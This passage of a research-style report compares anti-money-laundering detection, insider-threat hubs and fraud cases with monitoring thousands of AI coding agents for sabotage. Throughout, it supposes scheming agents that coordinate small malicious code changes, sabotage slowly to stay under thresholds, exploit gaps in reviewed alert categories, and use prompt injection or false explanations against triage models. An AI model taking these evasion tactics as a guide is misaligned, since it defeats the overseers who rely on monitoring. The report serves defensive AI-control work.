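One method is to search for each shape directly. To find the scheme above, software can list the accounts that A paid during the week and the accounts that paid Z, then count how many appear on both lists. Cycles are harder to find because there are so many chains of transfers to check. If each account pays ten others, there are ten billion possible chains of ten transfers from a single account, so the software has to limit how long the chains can be and how much time they can span.

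Altman and colleagues used a program that looked for cycles of up to ten transfers within one day and scatter-gathers within six hours. A second program combined the results with details such as the amount and currency to judge each transfer. The time limits make the search practical, but launderers can easily avoid it by moving money more slowly. The scheme in the example takes four days, so a six-hour search would miss its pattern.

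A graph neural network learns to detect laundering from labelled examples, so it doesn't need a list of shapes. It starts with a set of numbers for each account and transfer. In every round, the network combines each account's numbers with those of the accounts it has dealt with, so after two rounds the numbers for A reflect what happened two transfers away, at Z. The network then uses the numbers for a transfer and the accounts at both ends to estimate whether the transfer is laundering. Altman and colleagues used two rounds and sampled only some of each account's neighbours to save computing time.

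### Results on AMLworld

Testing these methods requires knowing which transfers are laundering, and real banks know this for only a small part of their data. Altman and colleagues therefore built AMLworld, which simulates people, companies and banks to generate artificial accounts and transfers. Some of the simulated actors earn money from crimes such as smuggling or extortion and try to launder it. The simulation tracks all illicit money from its source, so every laundering transfer is labeled.

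The published data come in three sizes, from 5 million to 180 million transfers, and each size has one version with a higher rate of laundering and one with a lower rate. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and detection rate (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The second detector, XGBoost, is a standard machine-learning program that used the results of the shape search.

| Dataset | Laundering transfers | Best graph neural network type (PNA) | XGBoost with shape search |
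|---|---|---|---|
| Small, higher | 1 in 981 | 57% | 63% |
| Small, lower | 1 in 1,942 | 16% | 27% |
| Medium, higher | 1 in 905 | 60% | 66% |
| Medium, lower | 1 in 1,948 | 28% | 28% |
| Large, higher | 1 in 807 | not tested | 43% |
| Large, lower | 1 in 1,750 | not tested | 24% |

On the medium dataset with more laundering, the graph network had a precision of 69 percent and a detection rate of 47 percent. In a million transfers, it would catch about 520 of 1,100 laundering transfers and raise about 230 false alarms. Its lift was more than 600, compared with PRODIGAL's 65, but the network trained on thousands of correctly labelled laundering transfers, while PRODIGAL had no labelled attacks to learn from.

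Performance fell sharply on the datasets with less laundering. In the medium dataset, about 510 of every million transfers were laundering, and the same type of network caught only about 100 of them, with about 180 false alarms. The lower base rate explains part of the drop. The criminals in these datasets also laundered less often and took longer over each scheme, which made the patterns harder to recognise, so slowness helps criminals evade graph methods too.

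Some of the missed transfers may be nearly impossible to detect. In the large dataset with less laundering, only about a fifth of the laundering transfers belonged to one of the eight shapes. The rest were payments that looked ordinary but used illicit money, such as a criminal's company paying its staff. AMLworld labels every later payment that uses the same money as laundering too, however many times that money has changed hands.

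Altman and colleagues compare AMLworld with a study of 180 million real transfers at an Italian bank. The study found gather-scatter and scatter-gather patterns in roughly 1 transfer in 21,000, nearly the same rate as in AMLworld. This suggests that the two patterns are about as common in AMLworld as in reality, but the Italian study may not have found every case.

Results also depend heavily on who builds the simulation. Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *AMLNet*, created about 1.09 million synthetic transfers, of which 0.16 percent were laundering, including structuring. Their detector reached a precision of 84 percent and a detection rate of 97 percent. Its F1 score was 90 percent, compared with 66 percent or less on AMLworld, which has a similar base rate. Much of the gap probably comes from AMLNet's schemes being easier to recognise. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic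 Data* (2025) reports that synthetic datasets also often omit useful details. For example, one from JP Morgan lacks the account holder's age and whether a payment was made online or in person.

### What a bank gains from seeing other banks

AMLworld contains many banks, so Altman and colleagues could measure what each would gain from sharing data. They first had each of the 30 busiest banks search for shapes and train a detector using only its own customers' transfers. They then put all the transfers into one graph and trained one detector for all the banks. The average F1 score rose from 4.9 to 20.8 percent in the medium dataset with less laundering, and from 8.7 to 22.1 percent in the large one. Sharing a detector but not the transfer graph generally gave a smaller improvement, so some of the gain came from having more training examples.

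The Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own, ran a similar experiment in *Project Aurora* (2023). Its synthetic data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions. Fixed rules applied separately at each institution caught at most 25 percent of the money launderers. A graph neural network with access to payments in all six countries caught about 80 percent.

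That comparison changes both the detector and the data. The false-alarm results separate the two effects better. Most of the machine-learning models trained on labelled examples raised about 40 percent fewer false alarms than the fixed rules when each institution used only its own data, and about 75 percent fewer when the models had data from the whole country. So for every 100 false alarms under the fixed rules, switching to these models removed about 40, and adding the wider data removed about 35 more. Simpler models gained little in detection from the wider data, probably because they made less use of the links between accounts.

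Aurora's design also favoured sharing. BIS chose schemes that ran through several institutions and countries, and every scheme finished within 14 days. The data had no missing fields. BIS concluded that real-world trials were essential to find out whether the approach was practical.

Privacy law is one obstacle to sharing data, so BIS also tested methods that don't reveal customers. Encrypting everything in a form that computers can still analyse was too demanding for the equipment. BIS instead encrypted the account details and added random noise to the rest, and the detection rate with all six countries fell only to about 75 percent. In another version, each country pooled its data internally and shared only what its model had learned, and the detection rate was about 70 percent.

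A later experiment, BIS's *Project Hertha* (2025), tested whether the operator of a national payment system could help the banks that use it detect money laundering. BIS and the Bank of England simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which made 1 percent of accounts and 0.04 percent of transactions illicit. Each bank could see everything about its own customers, while the operator could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and a code for each account.

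When each detector flagged 1 percent of accounts, the banks found 44 percent of the illicit ones and the operator found 39 percent. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49 percent. For types of scheme absent from the models' training data, the share rose more, from 33 to 41 percent. BIS reports that the scores helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at many banks, in some cases doubling accuracy. They helped little with schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with other payments.

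| Experiment | One bank alone | Wider view | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld, medium, lower | 4.9% | 20.8% | Average F1 score |
| AMLworld, large, lower | 8.7% | 22.1% | Average F1 score |
| Aurora | 40% fewer | 75% fewer | False alarms, compared with fixed rules |
| Hertha | 44% | 49% | Illicit accounts found |

All of these results come from synthetic data. Hertha's modest gain is probably the best guide to what a real bank could expect, because its banks started with good information about their own customers. Even Hertha left out business accounts, which produce many legitimate fan-ins and fan-outs and would make false alarms more common.

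### From money to code

The firm with 2,000 coding agents has an advantage over any bank, because it can record everything all its agents do. It could draw a graph of agents, instructions and files to look for unusual changes that connect to the same program. One agent might loosen a permission check, another might remove the log entry for it, and a third might leave an old password active. Together these changes would let an intruder in unseen, even though each could pass review.

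The comparison with money laundering has limits, though. A launderer wants the money back, so the scheme has to leave a path from the money's source to its destination, whereas agents that sabotage unrelated programs may leave no path. Honest agents working on one program also produce the same fan-in as saboteurs.

The firm also has no confirmed sabotage to train on. In Hertha, the operator's models found 39 percent of illicit accounts when trained on labelled cases but only 6 percent when they looked for anomalies, and 92 to 95 percent of the anomaly alarms were false. Labelled cases helped even with new types of scheme, where the models found 31 percent of illicit accounts with labels and 5 percent without. The firm could plant sabotage to create its own examples, but its detector would then learn only the kinds of sabotage the planters had thought of.

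### Pooling evidence across agents

Even without a visible path between agents, the firm can combine the evidence about them. Copies of one model share trained parameters, so it may make sense to treat all 2,000 as a single actor with one CUSUM chart. Whether this helps depends on how many of the copies have changed.

Suppose sabotage raises the flag rate from 1 to 1.1 percent. Detecting that increase takes about 400,000 tasks by the first-order formula. If the rate rises equally for all 2,000 agents, they complete that many tasks in four days. A chart tracking a single agent, which completes 50 tasks a day, would need 8,000 days, or about 22 years. In general, if n actors change by the same amount, pooling them builds up evidence n times as fast as tracking one.

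It takes the same number of tasks to trigger the alarm whether 2,000 agents complete them in four days or one agent completes them in 22 years. If the monitor catches 80 percent of sabotage, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of tasks it flags means that about 1 task in 800 is sabotaged. About 500 tasks are sabotaged before the alarm in either case, so the damage is the same.

The closer estimate for faint changes shortens the delays to about two days for the pooled chart and ten years for an average separate chart. If all the agents have changed, the firm would only have to wait for the first of its 2,000 separate charts to raise an alarm, which by a rough calculation would take about two years. Pooling would still be hundreds of times faster.

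If only one agent has changed, pooling hides it. The other 1,999 agents dilute the rise to 0.00005 percentage points. Information is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so if k of n agents change:

information per pooled task ≈ (k/n)² × I

Here I is the information per task from an agent that has changed. The pooled chart receives n times as many tasks a day as one agent's chart, so its evidence builds up n × (k/n)², or k²/n, times as fast. The table shows the first-order delays for the firm.

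| Agents that change | Each agent's own chart | One chart for all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 years | 43,000 years |
| 10 | 22 years | 430 years |
| 45 | 22 years | 21 years |
| 200 | 22 years | 1.1 years |
| 2,000 | 22 years | 4 days |

In practice, the pooled chart would never detect the changes with the longest delays, because it is allowed a false alarm every ten years. The two methods are equally fast when k²/n = 1, which for 2,000 agents means k is about 45. The firm doesn't know k, so it should run both kinds of chart.

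The firm could detect the sabotage even sooner by pooling only the agents that have changed. A chart for exactly the right ten agents would be ten times as fast as a separate chart for one of them, with a delay of 2.2 years. If the firm wrongly adds ten innocent agents, the pooled chart is only 10²/20, or five, times as fast as a separate chart. Missing five of the ten saboteurs slows it by the same amount.

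Checking every possible group of agents works much less well than knowing which group to check. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten agents from 2,000. If the firm raised its threshold to allow for that many charts, the delay in detecting the right group would grow from 2.2 years to more than eight.

Records that show which agents have something in common are therefore valuable even when they don't show wrongdoing. The firm could group agents by model version, by project, or by the instructions they received. Adding charts for 1,000 such groups to the 2,000 separate charts would lengthen each chart's first-order delay by only about 2 percent. But agents with the same instructions may also make the same honest mistakes, and a pooled chart would add those up as quickly as sabotage.

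## Turning alerts into investigations

A pooled chart can raise an alarm about a group of agents, but somebody still has to find out whether sabotage or honest mistakes caused the alarm. Banks investigate alerts on a large scale. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017. They employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work and spent about $2.4 billion on it.

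### From alert to report

Suppose a bank's software flags a customer who has made several cash deposits of $9,000 in ten days. A junior analyst checks the customer's occupation and account history. If the customer owns a restaurant that has always deposited this much cash, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive. If the customer is a salaried office worker, the analyst opens a case. A more experienced investigator then looks at where the money went, and may have branch staff ask the customer about it. If the investigator finds no reasonable explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR).

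FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) splits suspicious activity reporting into six stages: maintaining the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning some of them into cases, deciding whether to report each case, recording the reasons for not reporting, and filing the report. The table starts with 10,000 alerts and uses rates from the Bank Policy Institute's survey to estimate how many get as far as the police.

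| Stage reached | Number left | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10,000 | |
| Case | 1,900 | 19% of alerts |
| SAR | 800 | 42% of cases |
| Follow-up by law enforcement | 32 | 4% of SARs |

The table is only a rough guide because its rates come from different groups of banks. Thirteen banks supplied the 42 percent and eight supplied the 4 percent. The institute acknowledged in *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021) that 19 percent is probably too high, because the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud among their cases. The survey's totals suggest a smaller yield. The banks filed about 640,000 SARs from 16 million alerts, or 400 SARs per 10,000 alerts, and 4 percent of those 400 is 16. So somewhere between 1 alert in 300 and 1 in 600 led an agency to contact the bank, for example with a subpoena or a request for documents. This count excludes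 SARs that an agency read without contacting the bank.

FinCEN applied the 42 percent rate to all US financial institutions, which filed 2.3 million original SARs in 2019. It estimated that they reviewed about 5.6 million cases and closed 3.2 million of them without a report.

Investigation costs far more than detection. One large bank told the institute that it spent more than $111 million a year on its suspicious activity report (SAR) program, 70 percent of it on investigators. Banks say each SAR takes an average of 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimated 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN left out the first three stages of the process because it lacked data on them, and the banks have a reason to report a high figure because they want lighter rules.

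### Where the 90 to 95 percent comes from

*Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives the commonly quoted figure that on average 90 to 95 percent of money-laundering alerts are false. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), published by the research institute of the bank-messaging network SWIFT, gives a wider range of 70 to 95 percent. Redhead also estimates that 2 to 10 percent of alerts lead to a report, and that less than 10 percent of reports are of immediate use to the police.

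The published estimates of false positives that Redhead cites come from PwC (2010), Bain (2018), EY (2018) and McKinsey (2020). These are consulting firms that sell banks help with this problem, and none of the estimates is an official count. Redhead also interviewed 63 people, and those who gave a figure most often said 80 to 90 percent.

The bank survey roughly supports these estimates. In it, 81 percent of alerts never became cases and 96 percent never led to a SAR, and the popular range falls between those figures. The right figure depends on what counts as a false positive. Redhead counts only alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious, which excludes alerts that looked odd enough to open a case but not to file a SAR.

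An industry average also combines very different rates. In EY's survey, 14 percent of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5 percent in corporate banking, 1 percent in wealth management and 0.2 percent in capital markets. EY (2018) found that these rates had not improved since 2014.

### Why a filed report is not proof of crime

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves criminal money or is meant to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A bank could therefore correctly report an innocent customer who deposits inherited cash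 and refuses to discuss it.

The conversion rate therefore measures how often investigators remain suspicious, and it can change while precision stays the same. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts and 50 of them involve real laundering, so its precision is 5 percent. Investigators report 30 of the 50 launderers and 50 innocent customers, so the conversion rate is 8 percent. After a regulator fines a competitor, the investigators become more cautious and report 40 launderers and 160 innocent customers. The conversion rate rises to 20 percent, but the software's precision is still 5 percent.

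Banks appear to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) to protect themselves. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress for the banking industry, said that compliance officers had strong incentives to file as many SARs as possible in case a customer later turned out to be a criminal. The Wolfsberg Group says that banks have gradually lowered their threshold for filing. Both speak for banks that would like to file less, but the number of SARs filed by US institutions did grow, from about 2.75 million in 2019 to 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

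A better test would be what the police do with the reports. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10 percent of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a later study put the figure at 1 to 2 percent. The other reports go into databases, where they may help to connect accounts years later.

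FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers the cases that criminal investigators at the US tax agency opened that year. The main subject appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business in 88.6 percent of them, but only 11.7 percent began with such a report. These percentages measure how many investigations involve reports, and are little help in estimating how many reports are useful. Subjects of investigations in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that year, or 0.4 percent of all those filed. Other agencies use SARs too, so the share for all agencies is higher, but nobody has published it.

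FinCEN also reports that about 90 percent of the database users who answered a survey found the data valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that police will always value having more information. The response rate is also a problem, since the GAO found that only 2 to 10 percent of those asked replied to FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022. The GAO also found no government-wide data on how money-laundering investigations end, and without such data nobody can calculate the precision of bank alerts.

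### How an insider-threat hub works a case

Staff in an insider-threat hub follow a similar path but can consult more kinds of records. Suppose monitoring software at a government agency flags an employee's account for copying 400 files on a Sunday night. The staff first rule out an automatic backup. Door records show whether the employee was in the building, and the personnel file shows whether the employee had a deadline on Monday or has just resigned. The security file may list foreign travel that the employee failed to report. If no innocent explanation fits, the staff pass the case to investigators.

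A record helps only if it would look different for a malicious insider than for an innocent employee. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of malicious insiders have serious debts on file, compared with 10 percent of other employees. Finding a debt triples the odds, so an alert with a 1 in 500 chance of being real now has a chance of about 1 in 170. The debt is very weak evidence, although it can seem damning to anyone who already suspects the employee. A door record is much more informative if it shows that the employee was elsewhere while someone used the account at an office computer, because that points to a stolen password.

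Public audits of these programs provide more evidence about whether agencies have built them properly than about how many insiders they catch. In 2015, the GAO examined six parts of the Department of Defense and found that only three had developed a baseline of normal activity. In 2023, it reported that the Department of Energy, which looks after US nuclear weapons, had still not put seven required measures in place about nine years after setting up its program. Independent reviewers had already given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The measures were missing partly because the department had split responsibility for the program between two offices, which defeats the purpose of a hub.

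These audits don't include figures comparable to the banks', such as the share of hub alerts that become cases or the share of cases that turn out to be real.

### Société Générale: closing alerts one at a time

Société Générale, a French bank, received many alerts about its trader Jérôme Kerviel but still missed his fraud. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he had secretly bet about €50 billion on European share indexes, and it lost €4.9 billion closing the positions. He hid the risk by entering fictitious trades that appeared to cancel it out, then deleting or replacing them before anyone confirmed them with the other party.

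The bank's internal inspectors later identified more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading since 2006. They concluded that the control staff had generally followed their procedures. When a check turned up a discrepancy, staff asked Kerviel about it, and he gave an explanation or corrected the entry. They closed the matter even when the explanation was implausible, because their procedures did not require them to verify it. The alerts went to several departments, and nobody combined them. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading strategy, and the bank based its reply on what Kerviel had said.

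Staff uncovered the fraud when they looked for evidence he did not control. They contacted the bank he had named as the other party to some large trades, and the bank did not recognise the trades. A similar phone call about one of the earlier discrepancies might have exposed him much sooner.

Closed alerts still contain some evidence. If Société Générale had counted each trader's closed alerts, an unusually high count for Kerviel would have justified a proper investigation instead of another question to him.

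The firm with 2,000 coding agents could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who asks an agent why it loosened a permission check will probably get a fluent, reasonable answer. The reviewer should compare that answer with the task's instructions and run the code without the change to see whether the task needed it.

### TD Bank: alerts that nobody raised

TD Bank's monitoring failed before anybody could review an alert. In October 2024 its US business pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle US investigations, including a $1.3 billion penalty from FinCEN. The Justice Department found that the bank's automated system had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The system excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries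 US wages and direct debits.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Some of this activity was easy to notice, including large cash deposits that branch staff could see. According to the Justice Department, senior managers kept the compliance budget flat while the bank's profits and risks grew.

A conversion rate cannot show how much activity goes unmonitored. Two banks that each report a tenth of their alerts have the same conversion rate, even if one monitors all its payments and the other monitors only 8 percent. The bank that monitors less may even look more efficient, because it has fewer alerts to process and no backlog. The coding firm should therefore list every kind of action its agents can take and record which monitor covers each one. If no monitor covers changes to build scripts, for example, an agent can sabotage them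 every day without raising an alert.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from reviewing alerts that are nearly all false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues propose three signs of it in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026): many alerts that nobody decides on, a high false-positive rate, and a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who reviewed 100 alerts a day would see a real attack about once every 100 working days, and could close every alert unread and still be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

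Analysts cope by turning off whole categories of alerts, skimming for those marked severe, and trusting the software's severity score instead of investigating. These habits are especially dangerous with slow sabotage, because a saboteur who keeps each act small also keeps its severity score low.

Banks can make fatigue worse by rewarding speed. A former investigator told Redhead that first-level review was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers cared mainly about volume. Redhead found that banks often give this work to new graduates, few of whom stay long enough to become good at it. PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019) reports that banks tend to judge these staff by the number of alerts they clear, and recommends judging the quality of their investigations as well.

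It is less certain how much fatigue reduces analysts' accuracy. The evidence that their decisions get worse comes largely from their own descriptions, and a tired analyst may not notice what they miss. An organisation could measure the effect by having a second person review a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision, then comparing the results for the start and end of a shift.

### Learning from closed cases

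Organisations can use past decisions to improve their detectors. The Wolfsberg Group recommends feeding the results of investigations back into monitoring software, and using banks' knowledge of which alerts were productive to decide which searches to keep. But past decisions include reviewers' mistakes. If Société Générale had trained software on its closed alerts in 2007, Kerviel's trades would have been in the training data as more than 70 examples of innocent behaviour.

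Software trained on reviewers' decisions can amplify their errors. Suppose the coding firm's monitor raises 100 alerts about permission changes and 100 about deleted log entries, and 10 alerts in each group are real sabotage. Reviewers understand permissions well and confirm 9 of the 10. They find log entries confusing and confirm only 1 of the 10. Software trained on these decisions will estimate that 9 percent of permission alerts and 1 percent of log alerts are real. If the firm then asks it to halve the number of alerts, it will drop the log alerts.

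| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 200 | 100 |
| Real sabotage among them | 20 | 10 |
| Sabotage that reviewers confirm | 10 | 9 |
| Share of alerts confirmed | 5% | 9% |

The firm has stopped looking at half the sabotage, yet the change looks like a success because the share of confirmed alerts nearly doubles. Reviewers no longer see log alerts, so they will make no new decisions that could correct the error. An agent that noticed the gap could move all its sabotage there.

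The firm can reduce this risk by recording "no evidence found" separately from "innocent explanation confirmed", and using only the second group as training examples of honest work. It should also keep sending some low-ranked alerts to its best reviewers. If a later discovery, such as a security breach traced to an old code change, shows that the original decision was wrong, the firm should correct it in the training data.

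Banks have more trouble doing this because they seldom learn what happened to their reports. Congress passed a law in 2021 partly to give banks more regular feedback, according to FinCEN's (2026) proposal for new rules under it. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks also train on cases that staff raised themselves and on customers whose records the police have demanded. Both can include crimes the software missed.

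### Automated triage

Software can help with triage by gathering relevant records, ranking alerts, grouping related ones or closing some without human review. These uses carry very different risks. A reviewer may notice if a program gathers the wrong records, but nobody will look at an alert that the program has closed.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of automated alert triage and found that few of the systems had been tested in working security centres. Most studies relied on public test data or simulations. Vendors produced some of the field evidence, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant for security analysts. The survey is therefore good evidence that automated triage can work on test data, but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with real alerts over several years, as attackers and staff change.

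The useful error rate for a triage program is the share of real attacks that it wrongly closes. In the security centre where 1 alert in 10,000 was real, a program that wrongly closed only 1 alert in 100,000 could still miss a tenth of all real attacks. Measuring this share takes far more known attacks than most organisations have.

At the coding firm, a language model could check each flagged change, run the tests and write a summary in a few minutes, so even alerts that reviewers have no time for would get some investigation. But a scheming agent controls some of the text that the model reads, including code comments and the agent's account of the task. The agent could insert instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection, or write a persuasive false explanation, as Kerviel did. The firm can limit this by giving the model the original instructions and test results from sources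 that the agent cannot edit, and by never letting the model close an alert on the agent's explanation alone.

### Fewer alerts or more

The Wolfsberg Group argues that banks should concentrate on the risks they have observed and stop running searches that almost never lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). It also says that when banks change systems, they should accept that the new one will miss some of the cases that led to past SARs, because a model built to catch them all will raise far too many alerts.

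US regulators have moved in this direction. In 2025 FinCEN told banks that a short statement is usually enough when they decide not to file a SAR, according to VinciWorks' *US Treasury announces significant change to SAR process*. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks shift resources toward higher-risk customers and activities. It would also count effective use of AI monitoring tools in a bank's favour, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) reports. Raising the dollar limits would be a cruder way to cut the workload. The GAO reported in 2020 that doubling them would have reduced SARs by 21 percent in 2018.

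Reviewing fewer alerts can catch more sabotage if spending longer on each one improves the reviews. The coding firm's reviewers can check 90 alerts a day at 20 minutes each, or 30 at an hour each. Suppose they recognise half of the real sabotage in a 20-minute review and 90 percent of it in an hour. The longer reviews catch more only if the top 30 alerts contain at least 56 percent (0.5/0.9) of the sabotage in the top 90. A good ranking might achieve that for clumsy sabotage. Careful sabotage may be spread evenly across those 90 alerts, in which case the top 30 would contain only a third of it and the firm would catch more with 90 short reviews.

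The strongest evidence against cutting alerts comes from banks that did so to save money. PwC describes a US bank that regulators penalised in 2018. It had $340 billion in assets but only 25 to 32 people to investigate money-laundering alerts, and it effectively capped the number of alerts, allegedly at the level its staff could handle. The cap kept the workload manageable whether or not the discarded alerts were real. An alert budget for the coding firm would also limit alerts to what its reviewers can handle. Such a budget is reasonable if the firm regularly checks what falls below the threshold and hires more reviewers when it finds sabotage there.

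The coding firm can also limit which alerts people review and keep the rest, since storing them costs very little. Low-ranked alerts can still feed its CUSUM charts. If a chart raises an alarm, a reviewer can reopen all the alerts behind it, including those already closed, and investigate them together.

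## Tips, random audits and divided duties

Monitoring software rarely gives the first sign of workplace fraud. The most complete figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers, across 143 countries. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. A third ended within six months, but 5 percent ran for more than five years, with a median loss of $1.1 million.

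| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

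Accidents exposed slightly more frauds than automated monitoring did. Forty-nine percent of the victim organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring at the time. Even if every automated detection happened at one of those organisations, software would have been the first to find only about 6 percent of the frauds there.

This probably understates what monitoring achieves. The survey asked each investigator to describe only the largest fraud they had worked on since January 2024. Frauds that software stops early stay small, so they are less likely to appear in the survey.

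The survey also covers only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Twelve months is therefore the typical length of a detected fraud. Nobody knows how many undetected frauds are still running, or for how long, and they probably include those of the most careful fraudsters. ACFE's members estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud each year, but that figure is based on opinion rather than measurement.

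Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one. Employees trained to spot fraud were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit a tip that exposed one, after adjusting for how common training was. ACFE puts the figure at more than twice as likely because it compares the 71 percent of employee whistleblowers who had received training with the 29 percent who had not. But 67 percent of the victim organisations trained their employees, so about 67 percent of whistleblowers would have been trained even if training made no difference.

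The firm with 2,000 coding agents has fewer potential informants. Its engineers and customers can report odd results, and other agents could report what they see if they don't share the saboteur's aims. But an agent has no private life in which colleagues could notice warning signs. The most common sign in the survey was living beyond one's means, which 39 percent of fraudsters did.

### Ana Montes

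Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years while working as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, she joined the agency in 1985, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001. The Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how she avoided each of the agency's checks.

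Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, never took a classified document out of the building, because guards inspected bags at random. She memorised the contents instead. She believed that the agency could trace its employees' computer use, so she searched only for subjects that she could explain as part of her job. Her searches would therefore have looked normal against a behavioural baseline for a Cuba analyst. She also beat a polygraph test and kept her security clearance through two routine reinvestigations, although the one in 1991 found that she had given false information when she applied.

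A tip didn't stop her either. In April 1996 a coworker reported suspicions about her contacts and her behaviour during a crisis with Cuba. An investigator interviewed her that November, and other officials confirmed her account of a meeting that had worried the coworker. The investigator could not substantiate the allegations, and she kept spying for almost five more years.

The evidence that exposed Montes came from outside her work. According to CNN (2016), the FBI knew that an unidentified Cuban agent had visited the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time and had bought a particular model of computer in Alexandria, Virginia, in 1996. Scott Carmichael, a DIA officer who had questioned Montes in 1996, heard about the FBI's search four years later. He looked up which DIA employees had visited the base on those dates and recognised her name. The FBI then found the shop's record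 of her computer purchase.

The source of the FBI's clues is still partly secret. In the public version of the inspector general's review, censors blacked out the account of how suspicion fell on Montes and left only its heading, "Serendipity". One Defense Department official quoted by CNN said, "The only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." According to the review, the agents who confronted Montes told her they had information from a senior Cuban intelligence official.

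Better records and more cooperation would have made the investigators less dependent on luck. An earlier search for people who had travelled to Guantanamo produced no leads, and DoD OIG notes that one set of travel records was routinely destroyed after six months. The FBI planned to check the Defense Department but had not reached it. The failed 1996 inquiry helped, because Carmichael remembered it when he saw her name.

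### The xz Utils backdoor

Unlike a spy, who has to pass secrets to somebody, a saboteur may have no contacts through whom evidence could surface. The damage itself can still expose the scheme, as it did in 2024 with xz Utils, a free compression package used on many Linux systems.

The software engineer Andres Freund noticed over several weeks that logins to some of his machines through SSH, the standard program for controlling a computer remotely, were using too much processor time. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both symptoms to xz, where somebody had added a backdoor, hidden code that gives an outsider a way in.

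The culprit was a regular contributor to the project, according to OSnews, so the harmful files arrived among ordinary work. Someone who read through the project's public repository would have seen nothing wrong. Most of the malicious code was there, but inside two compressed files disguised as test data, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains. Another part appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies that users download.

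The first bad release came out in late February 2024, and Freund published his discovery on 29 March. The saboteur was patient, but the damage lasted only about five weeks after release because the backdoor was slow and caused errors. Without those problems, Freund would have had no reason to look.

### Watching behaviour and checking results

Most of the methods that banks and security teams use monitor behaviour, by recording what each person does and looking for anything unusual. An organisation can also check results, by examining whether the finished work does what it should, whoever produced it. At the coding firm, a behavioural monitor might flag that an agent opened a permissions file not mentioned in its task. A results check would test whether the program rejects a login with a cancelled password.

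Results checks have an advantage against slow sabotage because the standard for a correct result doesn't change with the agent's habits. An agent that loosens one permission check every day can make this look normal to software that learns from its history, but a test that tries a cancelled password will still show a fault if the password works.

Random audits of her work would have been useless against Montes, whose analysis was good enough to win her an award from the head of US intelligence. She did harm through what she told Cuba, which left no flaw in her work. Sabotage of software does have to leave something in the software, although a test may not trigger it. The Siemens contractor's logic bombs did nothing until a set date, and a backdoor may respond only to the person who planted it.

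The firm also has to check the version that customers receive. Even a perfect review of the xz repository would have missed the code that was only in the release archives. Building each release independently from the repository and comparing it with the published archive would have revealed the difference.

### Dividing duties

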